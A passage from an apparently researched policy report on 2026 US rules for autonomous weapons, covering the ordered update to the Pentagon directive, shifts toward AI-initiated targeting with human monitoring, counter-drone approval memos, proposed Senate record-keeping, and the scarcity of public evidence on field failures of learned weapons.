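In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text of the directive as the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version had appeared by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

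The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure, which covers failing to fire as much as firing wrongly. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks that a hurried update could pose to American and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Patriot cases support his concern, because testing against realistic friendly traffic might have exposed the broad criteria that led to the Tornado's loss.

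*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting guidance approved in April 2026. According to the guidance, a person now starts an action, but in expected future systems AI will start it and a person will monitor it. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing. The weapon then holds fire if a person has to start the attack, but fires if the person can only stop it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

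The department has been more explicit about the risks of inaction in its rules for buying and approving weapons against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memo telling officials to treat delays in approval as an operational risk. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Officials who refuse a request must record their reasons, and a request that gets no decision within 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November on a corrected version of guidance with the same aim. The memo makes it harder for officials to refuse requests, but it does not change the rules for using the weapons or address a weapon that fails to fire.

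Congress may add further requirements. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If officials recorded failures to fire at real threats as well as wrongful firings, designers could better estimate both risks when setting the threshold for firing.

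### No public field failures of learned weapons

There is no publicly documented case of a weapon controlled by reinforcement learning failing in the field. Public evidence on learned controllers in full-size combat aircraft comes from tests such as the X-62A flights, which had safety pilots on board.

A recent strike in Ukraine shows how hard such a case would be to recognise. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose the target, probably propane tanks. Investigators who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia computer and what seemed to be image-recognition software. Nothing in the account suggests that the drone used reinforcement learning. The account also doesn't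 establish that the drone malfunctioned, since it may have hit what its operators intended.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that learned weapons are safe. Armed forces rarely publish how they trained a weapon, and wreckage may not reveal it. A weapon that wrongly holds fire is even harder to detect, because the damage looks like an ordinary enemy success. Finding such errors would take continuous monitoring, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some still at an early stage. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.
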